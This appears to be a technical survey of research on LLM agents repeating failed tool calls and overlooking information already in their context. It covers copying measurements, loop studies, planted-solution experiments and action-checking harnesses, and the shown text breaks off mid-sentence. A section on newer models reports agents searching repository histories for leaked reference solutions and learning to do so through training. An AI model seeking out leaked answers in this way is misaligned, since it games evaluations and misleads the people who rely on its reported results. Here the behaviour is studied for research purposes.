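Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how the record of a failure changes the probability of the same call. Let c be the context before the attempt, a the call that fails, and o_fail the error that comes back. The *corrective gain* is

G = log π(a | c) − log π(a | c, a, o_fail)

where π(a | c) is the probability that the model writes the whole call, token by token. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7. If G is positive, the record of the failure makes the call less likely, as developers expect. If G is negative, the record makes the call more likely.

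Recording a failure puts the text of the call into the context and also reports that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral output, such as "Call recorded.", which doesn't reveal whether the call worked. This is a replacement test in which the action of interest is the failed call itself. Adding and subtracting the log-probability after the neutral output splits the change in two:

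```
copying = log π(a | c, a, o_neutral) − log π(a | c)
meaning = log π(a | c, a, o_fail)    − log π(a | c, a, o_neutral)

copying + meaning = log π(a | c, a, o_fail) − log π(a | c) = −G
```

In an invented example, an agent runs a check on `/backups/March`, but the folder is named `/backups/2026-03`. Before the attempt, the model had a 2% chance of writing this call. With the call and a neutral output in the context, the chance of writing it again is 12%. If the output is instead the error "no such folder", the chance is 10%.

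```
copying = ln(0.12 / 0.02) =  1.79
meaning = ln(0.10 / 0.12) = −0.18
G       = −(1.79 − 0.18)  = −1.61
```

The error lowered the chance of a repeat from 12% to 10%, but the agent was still five times as likely to write the call as it was before the attempt.

### Results from six small models

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The models worked in a simulated office with twelve tools for handling files, contacts, calendar events and so on. Gumaan took correct calls and introduced one mistake into each, such as writing a date as "September 19, 2026" when the tool requires 2026-09-19. Using the models' own mistakes would have distorted the comparison, because larger models make rarer and harder ones.

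The corrective gain was negative for all six models. It averaged −17.4 nats, or about −1 nat per token of the call, and copying accounted for 83% of it. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure.

| Model | Corrective gain | Copying | Meaning | Share among four calls, before and after | Exact repeats |
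|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

The last column gives the share of cases in which the model would repeat the failed call word for word if it always chose the most likely token. This share was zero for every model before the attempt and averaged 19% afterwards, with almost all of the increase coming from the three SmolLM2 models. For Qwen3 and Llama, the failed call became far more likely but was never the most likely choice.

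The correct call also became more likely, by 4.3 nats on average, because it shares most of its text with the failed call. But the failed call gained about 13 nats more than the correct one did. In a control with two of the models, the context recorded the failure of a different wrong call. The original wrong call was then 13.7 nats less likely than when the context contained it, so the effect depends largely on the exact text of the failed call rather than on the presence of any failure.

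These numbers are large partly because the mistakes were prepared in advance. A probability can't exceed 1, so if a model already writes a call half the time, its log-probability can rise by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An average rise of 17.4 nats is possible only because the models would almost never have written these calls, with a typical probability below 3 in 100 million. In an ordinary run, an agent repeats a call that it chose itself and that was likely from the start. Copying can then raise the probability less, and the agent may repeat the call because the context still contains whatever led to it the first time.

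### How an error can be read and still be outweighed

Gumaan attributes the copying to induction heads, which earlier research found inside language models. These attention heads find an earlier passage that matches the current text and make the token that followed it more likely. A failed call is an easy match because the agent is again about to write a call, often to the same tool, and every token it repeats lengthens the match. To prevent the repeat, the error has to change the model's choice at the few tokens where the correct call differs from the failed one, such as those of the date. Gumaan didn't examine the models' attention heads, so this explanation is plausible but untested for these calls.

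In the office tasks, an error made every model more likely to repeat the call than a neutral output did (the meaning term was positive in each case), possibly because the error names the tool and the argument again. In the two models used for further tests, neither shortening the error to a bare category nor adding a hint about the correct argument detectably changed the chance of a repeat. A second failure of the same call raised its log-probability by another 3.3 nats, so an agent that has already repeated a call becomes more likely to repeat it again.

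An error message can make a model less likely to repeat a failed call, but the effect of copying can outweigh it. The best evidence comes from a second set of tasks, in which three of the models repaired short Python programs and received the interpreter's real error messages. For SmolLM2-360M, the message lowered the log-probability of the failed program by 0.67 nats, which would roughly halve its probability if nothing else changed. Copying raised the log-probability by 71 nats, about 106 times as much.

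For the office tasks, there is little evidence that the models read the errors. Gumaan didn't ask them factual questions about the errors, and five of the six models were at least as likely to repeat a call after a report that it had failed as after an invented report that it had succeeded. This comparison is hard to interpret, because an agent that understood both reports would have no reason to repeat the call after either. The neutral output, "Call recorded.", may also give an agent a reason to move on, so the meaning term may understate how much the error discourages a repeat.

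An agent may therefore repeat a failed call because the model didn't read the error, or because it read the error but the error had too little effect on what it did next. Asking the model why the call failed would help distinguish these cases.

### Four ways to prevent repeats

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work on 24 office tasks by itself, with up to six steps per task, and varied what the harness did after a failed call. The model now made its own mistakes, and it always chose the most likely token. In the table, a run counts as a loop if the model used all six steps and repeated an action.

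| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks completed | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps the call but blocks a repeat | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Replaces the call and blocks a repeat | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Keeps the call and adds an instruction not to repeat it | 58% | 24% | 17% |
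| Deletes the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The harness can replace the failed call and its error with a short description, such as "An attempt to create an event failed because an argument had the wrong format." It can generate this line from its own error codes without another model. In the tests with prepared mistakes, this removed 76% of the rise in the failed call's log-probability. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well in the two models that received it, so the benefit came from removing the text of the call, not from the explanation. On program repair, the failed program became less likely than before the attempt.

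The description helped less when the model acted on its own. Repeats fell from 31% to 16%, but the drop could be due to chance. In one task, the model converted 88 kilometres to miles and then tried to save the result with a call that the harness rejected. It wrote the same faulty call five times, even though the harness had replaced each earlier attempt with a description. It can't have copied the call from the context, so it must have arrived at it again from the task and the tool descriptions.

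The harness can also leave the context unchanged and stop the model from completing the same call during generation. It compares the text so far with earlier failed calls, and if only the last token is missing, it sets that token's probability to zero. Blocking the first token would also rule out a corrected call that starts the same way.

This reduced repeats from 31% to 8%, a clear effect even with 24 tasks, but the model completed no more tasks than before. On the kilometre task, it used the error message without correcting its mistake, keeping the faulty call and adding fragments of the message as an extra argument. Across all runs, 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a tool call, a problem that neither the block nor the description could fix.

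In tests with prepared mistakes, a system-prompt instruction not to repeat the failed call left the log-probability of a repeat practically unchanged (+0.07 nats, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.21). The failed call remained in the context, so the model could still copy it. Gumaan also cites earlier research in which telling a model not to mention something made it more likely to mention it.

The evidence from the free runs is less clear. Repeats fell from 31% to 24%, which could be due to chance. On matched tasks, the estimated change was −17 percentage points for the instruction (interval −44 to +12) and −14 for the description (−32 to +2), so we can't tell from this experiment which reduces repeats more. The instruction was the only change that increased the share of completed tasks, from 42% to 58%. Gumaan suggests that the instruction may make the model more careful in general, but the experiment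 didn't test this.

Deleting the failed call keeps the model from copying it, but also restores the context in which the model made the mistake. A model that always chooses the most likely token then writes the same call again. The 80% in the table is close to the maximum, because the first failure in a run can't be a repeat. For example, if one successful call precedes five identical failures, four of the five are repeats.

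Deleting the failed attempt should work better with an agent that samples its tokens. If the agent has a 60% chance of writing the wrong call each time, the chance that four fresh attempts all repeat it is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. This may explain why another 2026 study, by Zhanfu Yang, recommends the opposite of what Gumaan found. According to Gumaan, Yang fitted a model to results from a software benchmark and estimated that errors were 7.1 times as common when an earlier failed attempt was still in the context.

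Gumaan concludes that the context has to change after a failure, and by something other than the failed call. The added text may not need to explain much. Gumaan cites an experiment by Zenkri and Brock in which an agent solved a mechanical puzzle up to 2.85 times as often when it received degraded observations, because it got stuck in fewer loops.

### Click loops

Agents that operate websites often repeat actions without receiving an error message. In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use web pages from screenshots and examined 100 of its runs on live websites. In 29 runs, the agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same. In another 22, it repeatedly returned to the previous page, and 20 ended in a long series of scrolls.

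These shares don't measure how often loops caused failure. Only 11 of the 100 runs ended with the agent finishing the task or giving an answer, but an automatic judge counted 33% of this model's runs on the full benchmark as successful. Unless the sample was unusual, the judge probably accepted some runs that contained loops.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the agent fails to notice that its clicks have no effect. But they describe the model as choosing each action from the current screenshot, so its context may contain no record of earlier clicks. If so, an unchanged page gives the model the same input again, much as deleting a failed attempt does. The model would then have no evidence that it had already tried the click, and the failure would be due to information missing from its context. Adding the last few actions to the context, or a note that the page didn't change, would test this.

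Larger models also get stuck. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that computer-use agents built on 2025 models often repeated the same misplaced click or tried to save a file they had already saved, but it gives no rates.

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers assigned a main cause to each of 102 failed GPT-5.5 runs. Repeated scrolling up and down was the most common, at 31.4%. Exact repetition of an action in the same state accounted for 6.9% and clicks that changed nothing for 3.9%. Scrolling usually works as intended, so most of these loops are more like a fruitless search than a repeated failed call.

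The seven runs with exact repetition are still informative because the harness checked the result of every action in a separate step. This step compared the page before and after the action, recorded whether the action had achieved its purpose, and updated a memory that the model received before its next choice. If those records were accurate, the agent repeated an action after being told in writing that it had failed. But a language model wrote the records, and Gan and colleagues found that it sometimes recorded progress the agent had not made.

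### Edit-failure loops

Coding agents can get stuck in a loop of failed edits. In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this happened in fewer than 4% of the failed runs of agents built on six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They compare this with 23.4% for GPT-4 in the original analysis of SWE-agent, an early harness for coding agents.

The drop is large, but the two figures come from different tasks, harnesses and lists of failure types. A language model sorted the recent runs, and its shares differed from human reviewers' by up to 20%. An agent in an edit loop may send a different edit each time, so even the older figure isn't a rate of exact repetition. Exact repeats were also rare after the injected faults in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*.

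### Do larger models still copy failed calls?

How often agents loop depends on how often their calls fail and how likely they are to repeat a failed call. Recent models may have fewer edit loops because they write better edits, because newer editing tools reject fewer edits, or because training has taught the models to try something else. Copying could have become weaker too, but the benchmark figures can't show this because they don't separate failures from repeats. Some loops persist with GPT-5.5, but that is equally weak evidence that copying causes them.

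Gumaan's results suggest that copying may weaken as models get larger. SmolLM2 is the only model family in the study with several sizes, and its copying term in the office tasks fell from 21.7 nats at 135 million parameters to 16.1 at 360 million and 11.7 at 1.7 billion. The meaning term hardly changed, so the error messages did no more to reduce repeated calls in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

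A line fitted through all six models reaches a corrective gain of zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves this point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan gives the estimate mainly to show how unreliable it is. Even the lowest estimate is more than ten times the size of the largest model tested, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Frontier models also receive much more training in using tools, which could change the effect of an error message in ways a trend based on size can't predict.

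The probe needs only a few hundred short computations per model, but it requires token probabilities, which many developers of closed models don't provide. Researchers can sample outputs instead if the test starts from calls the agent chose itself. They would run a replacement test just after such a call failed, comparing the real error with a neutral output and with a description in place of the call.

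If a frontier model repeated the call in 30 of 100 samples with the error, 32 with the neutral output and 3 with the description, the text of the failed call would be the main cause, as in the small models. If it repeated the call in 4 samples with the error and 32 with the neutral output, the error would be preventing most of the repeats. If the rate was about 30 in all three conditions, neither the text of the call nor the error would explain the repeats, and the researchers would have to look for the cause in the task, the tool descriptions or the earlier history.

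## Useful information that enters the context and is not used

In Gumaan's tests, small models repeated calls after receiving an error that should have stopped them. Agents also often ignore useful outputs that aren't errors, such as the name of a file that contains the answer. Researchers have studied this by placing useful information where an agent will come across it, and by searching failed runs for actions that contradict something the agent had already seen.

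### Planted solutions

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. Two were Terminal-Bench, which has 80 command-line tasks such as processing data or administering a system, and SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in code repositories. In both, they saved the solution as `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. The third was AppWorld, in which an agent handles everyday jobs such as sending messages and payments through simulated apps. They added a command to the list the agent sees when it asks for help, and described it as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

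A run counts as a *discovery* if a command brings the file name or the help entry into the context. It counts as an *interaction* if a command refers to the solution, for example by opening or running the file. Discovery means the harness delivered the information, and interaction is a sign the agent used it.

Each agent attempted every task ten times. The chance that at least one of k attempts includes an interaction is

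interaction@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

where n is the number of attempts at a task, c is the number with an interaction, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent interacts with the solution in 4 of 10 attempts, the value for that task is 0.4 for one attempt and 1 − 20/120, or 0.83, for three. The formula for discovery is the same.

The table gives the rates for a single attempt. The last column shows interactions divided by discoveries. The version of Command A in the table had extra training on terminal tasks.

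| Benchmark | Model | Discovered | Interacted | Interacted after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
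| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | under 1% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | under 1% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most runs, agents ignore the solutions they discover. This is clearly true on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench, two of the three models interacted with the solution in most runs where they discovered it.

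The prompts explain some of the differences between benchmarks. The AppWorld prompt required the agent to call the help command first, so the high discovery rates there don't show that agents explored by choice. The Terminal-Bench prompt required the agent to investigate every file it discovered before starting the task. Interaction rates there are higher than they would be without that instruction, and an agent that never opened `solution.sh` disobeyed the prompt.

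Interaction is only a rough measure of use. The researchers detected it by checking whether any command contained text such as `solution.sh` or `cli solution`. This method counts a command that deletes the file as interaction, but misses one that prints every script in the folder without naming them.

The success rates provide a check. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the planted solution in 17.4% of runs, and it fails 54.1% of the time without one. If every interaction had led to success, and interactions had been equally common on tasks it would otherwise have failed, its success rate would have risen by 0.174 × 0.541, or about 9 percentage points. It rose by 1.0 point, from 45.9% to 46.9%. On Terminal-Bench, the same calculation predicts a rise of 21 points, but the success rate rose by 11.4.

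Agents may have interacted with the solution mostly on tasks they could solve anyway, or they may have looked at it without applying it. Running the solution file also didn't guarantee success, since gpt-oss-120b completed 81.7% of Terminal-Bench runs when the prompt told it to find and execute the file. String matching may miss some interactions, but the success rates suggest that agents relied on the solutions less often than the interaction rates imply.

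### Reasoning, prompts, tools and training

With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b followed up a much larger share of its discoveries on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, the share rose from 17.7% with low reasoning to 36.7% with medium and 45.7% with high. On SWE-Bench, it rose from about 2% to 6% and then 18%. On AppWorld, the model almost never called the solution command at any setting.

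More directive prompts also led the model to interact with the solution more often. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did so in 23.1% of runs with a basic prompt, 29.3% when told to explore the environment first, 30.1% when also told to be curious, and 37.1% (the figure in the table) when told to investigate every file. The last prompt also gave the best success rate on the unmodified benchmark, 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the basic prompt, though a difference of this size on 80 tasks could partly be due to chance.

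Giving the agent an extra tool had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a file editor. They ran a version of Command A trained on bug fixes in two harnesses, Terminus and SWE-agent. The table shows how often the agents interacted with a solution they had discovered.

| Model and harness | Command line only | With editor |
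|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 18% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 18% | 9% |
| Command A, Terminus | 23% | 20% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 12% | 6% |

The editor roughly halved the rate of interaction with the solution in SWE-agent but had a smaller effect in Terminus. Agents that interacted with the solution did so at about the same point with the editor (median step 18) as without it (median step 15), so the editor seems to have prevented interactions rather than delayed them. The researchers suspect that an agent with a dedicated editing tool goes straight to editing, while one with only a command line has to look around first. Part of the drop would be an artefact if the string matching covered only shell commands, and so missed files opened in the editor.

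The editor also raised the success rate in all four cases. The paper's claim that the most curious configurations perform best on the original benchmarks therefore holds for the prompts but not for the tools.

The effect of training is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers trained separate versions of Command A on a broad set of terminal tasks, AppWorld tasks, and bug fixes. On AppWorld, the version trained on AppWorld succeeded more often on a single attempt than the broadly trained one (44.2% compared with 34.5%) but interacted with the solution less often (3.7% compared with 6.3%). This result fits their view that narrow training makes agents less responsive to the unexpected.

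On Terminal-Bench, the AppWorld version also interacted with the solution less often, in 40.8% of runs compared with 50.3%. But it also discovered the solution less often, and both versions interacted with it about 63% of the time once they had discovered it. Narrow training had made the agent explore less there, but had not made it less likely to use what it found. On SWE-Bench, by contrast, the version trained on bug fixes interacted with the solution more often than the broadly trained one, in 21.5% of runs compared with 14.8%.

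Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents learn to ignore surprises because their training examples contain so few. In a successful example run, tools usually return what the agent was looking for, so the model learns to seek particular information and act on it. To counter this, they tried three other kinds of training data, including runs in which files disappeared and came back. None of them raised the interaction rate, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

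### Does the agent think it would be cheating?

An agent may avoid using a solution because doing so looks like cheating. The prompts for all three benchmarks included an instruction to complete the task "all by yourself" without asking the user for help, and a model could take this as a reason not to copy an answer.

The researchers looked for deliberate avoidance in the agents' reasoning text. They took the runs in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 discovered the solution but did not interact with it, and used GLM-4.7 to classify what the agent wrote and did in the three turns after each discovery. GLM-4.7 found no runs in which the agent suspected a trap. It found that the agent stated a preference for its own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs on any benchmark.

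On SWE-Bench, at least 96.8% of these runs contained no mention of the solution. The paper's main text describes the runs in general this way, but on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in about half of them, usually without planning to open it. In one AppWorld run, the same model listed `solution` among eleven available apps, then went to the phone app because the task was to send a text message. It had evidently read the command's name without treating it as relevant.

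The judge had no category for agents that considered the solution off limits, though it might have counted such runs as a preference for the agent's own approach. A model can also avoid something without writing down why. Other results give better evidence.

Renaming the Terminal-Bench file from `solution.sh` to `README.md` left gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate almost unchanged, at 37.5% of runs. If the model had avoided `solution.sh` because opening it seemed wrong, it should have opened the README more often, since reading a README is ordinary work. A more explicit name did not increase interactions either. On SWE-Bench, the model interacted with a file called `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` in 7.0% of runs, compared with 8.4% for `SOLUTION.sh`.

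gpt-oss-120b's behaviour also varied between attempts. It interacted with the solution in at least one of its ten attempts on 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent refusal to use it.

The researchers also added a user message when the agent made the discovery, asking it to reflect on whether anything it had seen could be relevant to the task. The message didn't mention the solution or give permission to use it, but the interaction rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. The message may have worked partly as a hint that there was something to find.

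Reluctance to cheat is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the missed solutions on Terminal-Bench. It is harder to rule out on AppWorld, where the help entry openly offers the answer and the researchers didn't try an innocent description. They could replace the entry with one that offers the user's notes on the task, which an agent has good reason to read. If agents ignored that entry too, reluctance to cheat could not be the reason.

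The experiments also don't show whether the agents read the entry correctly, because nobody asked them what the command would do.

The agents could use a solution when its content was in the user's request, where gpt-oss-120b completed 76.3% of Terminal-Bench runs. When the researchers put the content in the model's own first reasoning step instead, the model completed 61.7%, not far above the 55.9% it completed with the file in the folder. The safety warnings in SEAM also had much more effect in the user's instruction than on the screen.

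An agent that ignores a planted solution can still solve the task the ordinary way, so ignoring it isn't a failure in itself. These rates measure how agents respond to unexpected help, not how often they disregard information they need.

### Newer models and leaked answers

Engländer and colleagues tested models from 2025, but more recent agents do use answers that benchmark developers accidentally leave in the environment. The public version of SWE-Bench-Pro, a software benchmark, included repository histories with the later fixes. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing these fixes lowered the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.5% to 50.6%. The rate fell by 3.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.3 for GPT-5.4, while the changes for other models could be explained by chance.

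*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports the same problem in 300 tasks from another benchmark. Removing the fixes lowered success rates by 8 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 5 for Kimi 2.6 and 2 for Qwen 3.6-flash. None of the eight models tested did better without the fixes. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, found that agents had discovered a cybersecurity task's solution in a configuration file.

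These drops show that the leaked fixes helped, but they don't show how many agents came across a fix and ignored it. The software company Superconductor comes closer to measuring this in *preventing agent cheating*, where 49 of 339 coding runs retrieved the reference solution and 32 of those 49 (65%) reused it directly. That is far above the 18% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-Bench. But these agents had searched the repository's history with various filters until they found the solution, whereas gpt-oss-120b usually just saw a file name in a listing.

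Newer models often look for answers on purpose. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every model tested on hard software problems searched for an existing solution, although the environment contained none. Gui attributes this to training in environments that leaked answers. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes an agent that learned during training to find reference solutions in the repository history.

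Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to use leaked answers if doing so earns a reward. This makes a general reluctance to cheat even less plausible, at least for these models, and is compatible with the idea that agents act on what they are looking for. Finding out whether newer models would follow up a solution they weren't looking for would require repeating the planted-solution experiment with them.

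### Overlooked facts in failed runs

In ordinary failures, the facts that agents overlook are usually part of the task, so there is less doubt that the agents should have used them. Jiang and colleagues focus on writes, their term for actions that change something, such as placing an order or deleting an email. They call a write *overlooked* if it contradicts information already in the context, and *incomplete* if the agent acts before obtaining information it needs.

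In one example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other items. If the agent places the order without looking at the cart, the write is classed as incomplete. If the agent displayed the cart earlier but still ordered everything in it, the write is classed as overlooked.

Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on AppWorld and 30 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning an apple and putting it on a desk. They attributed 10 of the AppWorld failures (33%) and 20 of the ALFWorld failures (67%) mainly to overlooked information. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 19 to 51% for AppWorld and 49 to 81% for ALFWorld. Another 11 AppWorld failures and 8 ALFWorld failures were incomplete.

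These are shares of failures, not of all runs. GPT-5-mini failed 32 of 109 ALFWorld tasks in the main experiment, so if two-thirds of its failures involve overlooked information, that is about 20% of runs. On AppWorld, it failed 36% of the standard tasks and 58% of the harder ones, so if about a third of those failures involve overlooked information, that is about 12% and 19% of runs. The share could be higher, because the model may also overlook outputs in runs that succeed.

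The ALFWorld figure is also less reliable than it looks, because a script assigned the labels by how far the agent had got and never checked whether an action contradicted an observation. The script labelled a failure as overlooked if the agent had seen the object but not picked it up, had picked it up but not cleaned it as required, or had cleaned it but not put it in the right place. An agent that remembered where the apple was but ran out of steps before reaching the desk would get the same label as one that forgot the apple.

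For AppWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 read each run and chose the main cause from a list. One option, that the agent had called the right tool but ignored the field or row that mattered, is much closer to the definition. However, Claude also received the evaluation report, which showed what the agent should have done, and a field that looks decisive in hindsight may have been one of hundreds when the agent chose its action. Claude also had to distinguish overlooking a fact from reasoning badly about it, which is difficult from a log alone.

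How often agents appear to overlook information depends heavily on what researchers count. Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error in 68 of 95 failed multi-agent runs (72%), and in 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the error occurred. But they traced only 10 of the 95 failures (11%) to an observation that an agent had misread or dropped. Most failures began with a poor decision or an invented fact, and the contrary evidence was a missed chance to recover.

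### Checking each action against the record

Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook facts that are many steps back or buried in a long response, as models did in the long-context studies. Their method, ACCORD, which they apply to AppWorld, tries to show the agent the relevant facts just before it changes anything.

1. The harness makes a list of the tool calls that change something. It can usually do this from the tools' technical descriptions, and otherwise a language model sorts them.
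2. When the agent proposes a call on the list, the harness holds it back and gives a second model the proposed call, the task and the full record of the run. Submitting the final answer counts as such a call.
3. The second model copies out each requirement in the task word for word and searches the record for outputs that show whether the call meets it.
4. If the record doesn't settle a point, the second model looks it up. It can read from the apps but not change anything.
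5. It then approves or rejects the call. After an approval, the harness runs the call. After a rejection, the harness adds the second model's evidence to the agent's context, and the agent proposes a new call.

In the backup example, the harness would hold back the command that deletes the March folder. The second model would find the line stating that the folder holds the only remaining copy of the billing records, and the agent would receive that line again right before choosing its next action.

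The protection has limits. The second model approves a call if it can't tell whether the call is right, and after a fixed number of rejections in a run, the harness executes even the calls that the second model rejects. ACCORD also can't restore a warning that the harness cut before saving the record.

The message that follows a rejection doesn't always contain the decisive fact. The second model is instructed to name the calls the agent should make and to leave out its own conclusion. In one example, an agent is about to send $50 as its share of a $120 bill split among four people. The second model calculates that each share is $30 but doesn't include this figure in its message. It tells the agent to look up the user's profile, consider how many people are involved and recalculate.

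On ALFWorld, the second model writes a report before each action rather than approving or rejecting anything. The report covers where the agent is, what it is carrying, which objects it has seen and which places it hasn't visited. The agent then chooses its action again with the report in its context.

### How much of the gain comes from restored evidence

ACCORD adds two instructions to the agent's own prompt. One tells it to inspect the content that tools return instead of guessing, and the other tells it to survey the available tools before starting. The table shows the share of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5-mini completed with different parts of the method. In Self-Refine, an earlier technique, the agent reviews each proposed change itself.

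| Configuration | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| Self-Refine | 60.1% | 40.1% |
| Survey prompt only | 61.9% | not tested |
| Inspection prompt only | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| Both prompts | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Both prompts and the second model (ACCORD) | 78.0% | 62.6% |

ACCORD raised the completion rate on the harder tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%, but the two prompts account for 18.4 points of the 20.6-point gain. The second model added only 2.2 points, or about 9 of the 417 tasks, which could be due to chance. On the standard tasks, it added 6.0 of the 14.3 points. The prompts produced most of the gain on the harder tasks, even though Jiang and colleagues describe them as support and say the grounding happens in the second model. The second model might add more to an agent without the prompts, but the ablations don't include that combination.

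The prompts probably help mainly by making the agent gather new information. By its tenth state-changing call on the standard tasks, an agent with the full method had made an average of 40.2 read-only calls, compared with 24.3 for the ordinary agent. Some of these calls may have repeated earlier ones, which would put a fresh copy of old evidence near the decision, but the counts don't separate repeated reads from new ones.

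The second model's contribution also combines two effects, because the model can search the record and look things up. If the prompts mostly add new information, restoring old evidence accounts for at most a few points of the gain on AppWorld.

Self-Refine is the closest to a test without new evidence, because the agent reconsiders each change but doesn't look anything up. It made the results slightly worse on both sets of tasks. According to Jiang and colleagues, the agent often rejected its own actions because of mistaken assumptions about the environment. Having the earlier outputs in the context during a second look was evidently not enough, although an agent instructed to quote them might have done better.

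The best evidence that restoring old information helps comes from ALFWorld. There, the second model's report consists mostly of facts from the record, and the model checks the environment only where the record is incomplete or may be out of date. The method raised the number of completed tasks from 77 to 85 of 109 for GPT-5-mini, from 88 to 96 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 36 to 44 for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each model gained 8 tasks, which could be due to chance for any one model but is less likely to be for all three. The agent also got a second chance to choose each action and a prompt to explore first, so the report may not explain the whole gain.

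Researchers could separate the two kinds of evidence on AppWorld by comparing two versions of ACCORD. In the first, a second model could quote the record but not look anything up, while in the other it could look things up but would see only the task and the proposed call. The first version would show how much agents gain from information they already had.

Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents had left unused could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 failed runs. But they didn't rerun any of the agents with such a reviewer, and in the AppWorld tests the second model helped far less than one would expect from that figure.

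## Correct reading followed by a wrong action

Showing an agent an earlier tool output again may not help much if the model read it correctly the first time and still chose the wrong action. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li and colleagues measured how often models make this kind of error by asking them, at single decision points, what they had seen and what they would do next.

### Separate questions about facts and actions

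Li and colleagues tested 14 "System One" models, named after psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. Such a model receives a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Jev, a commercial System One model from TypeSafe AI, never generates text, according to *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026). Li and colleagues also tested three ordinary language models that had to pick an option without reasoning first. For comparison, they added GPT-6.1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

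The test used 19,663 decision states from text games, customer service, coding and other tasks. Each state contains a goal, the actions so far with their outputs, any rules that apply, and every action the agent could take next. The researchers asked each model to choose an action and to answer factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded, what the agent was holding, or whether a policy permitted a certain action. The models answered every question separately, so a factual question couldn't influence the choice of action.

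A state counts as read correctly only if the model answers every factual question about it correctly. Each state has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the model read it correctly and whether the action was acceptable. The table shows the percentage of states with each outcome for GPT-6.1 and three of the other systems.

| System | Facts right, action right | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong |
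|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Jev | 66.0 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Kev-9B | 41.6 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 19.0 |

GPT-6.1 chose a wrong action in 11.6% of states, including 9.9% where it had read the tool output correctly. About 85% of its errors therefore followed correct reading. This share tends to be higher for more accurate models, rising from 49% for Kev-9B to 73% for Jev and 81% for Gemma. Li and colleagues conclude that stronger systems mainly misread less, but still choose wrong actions after reading correctly.

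The 85% figure is easy to misinterpret. GPT-6.1 answered all the factual questions correctly in 94.3% of states, so if misreading had no connection with wrong actions, about 94% of its errors would follow correct reading. The actual share is lower because misreading and wrong actions do go together:

```
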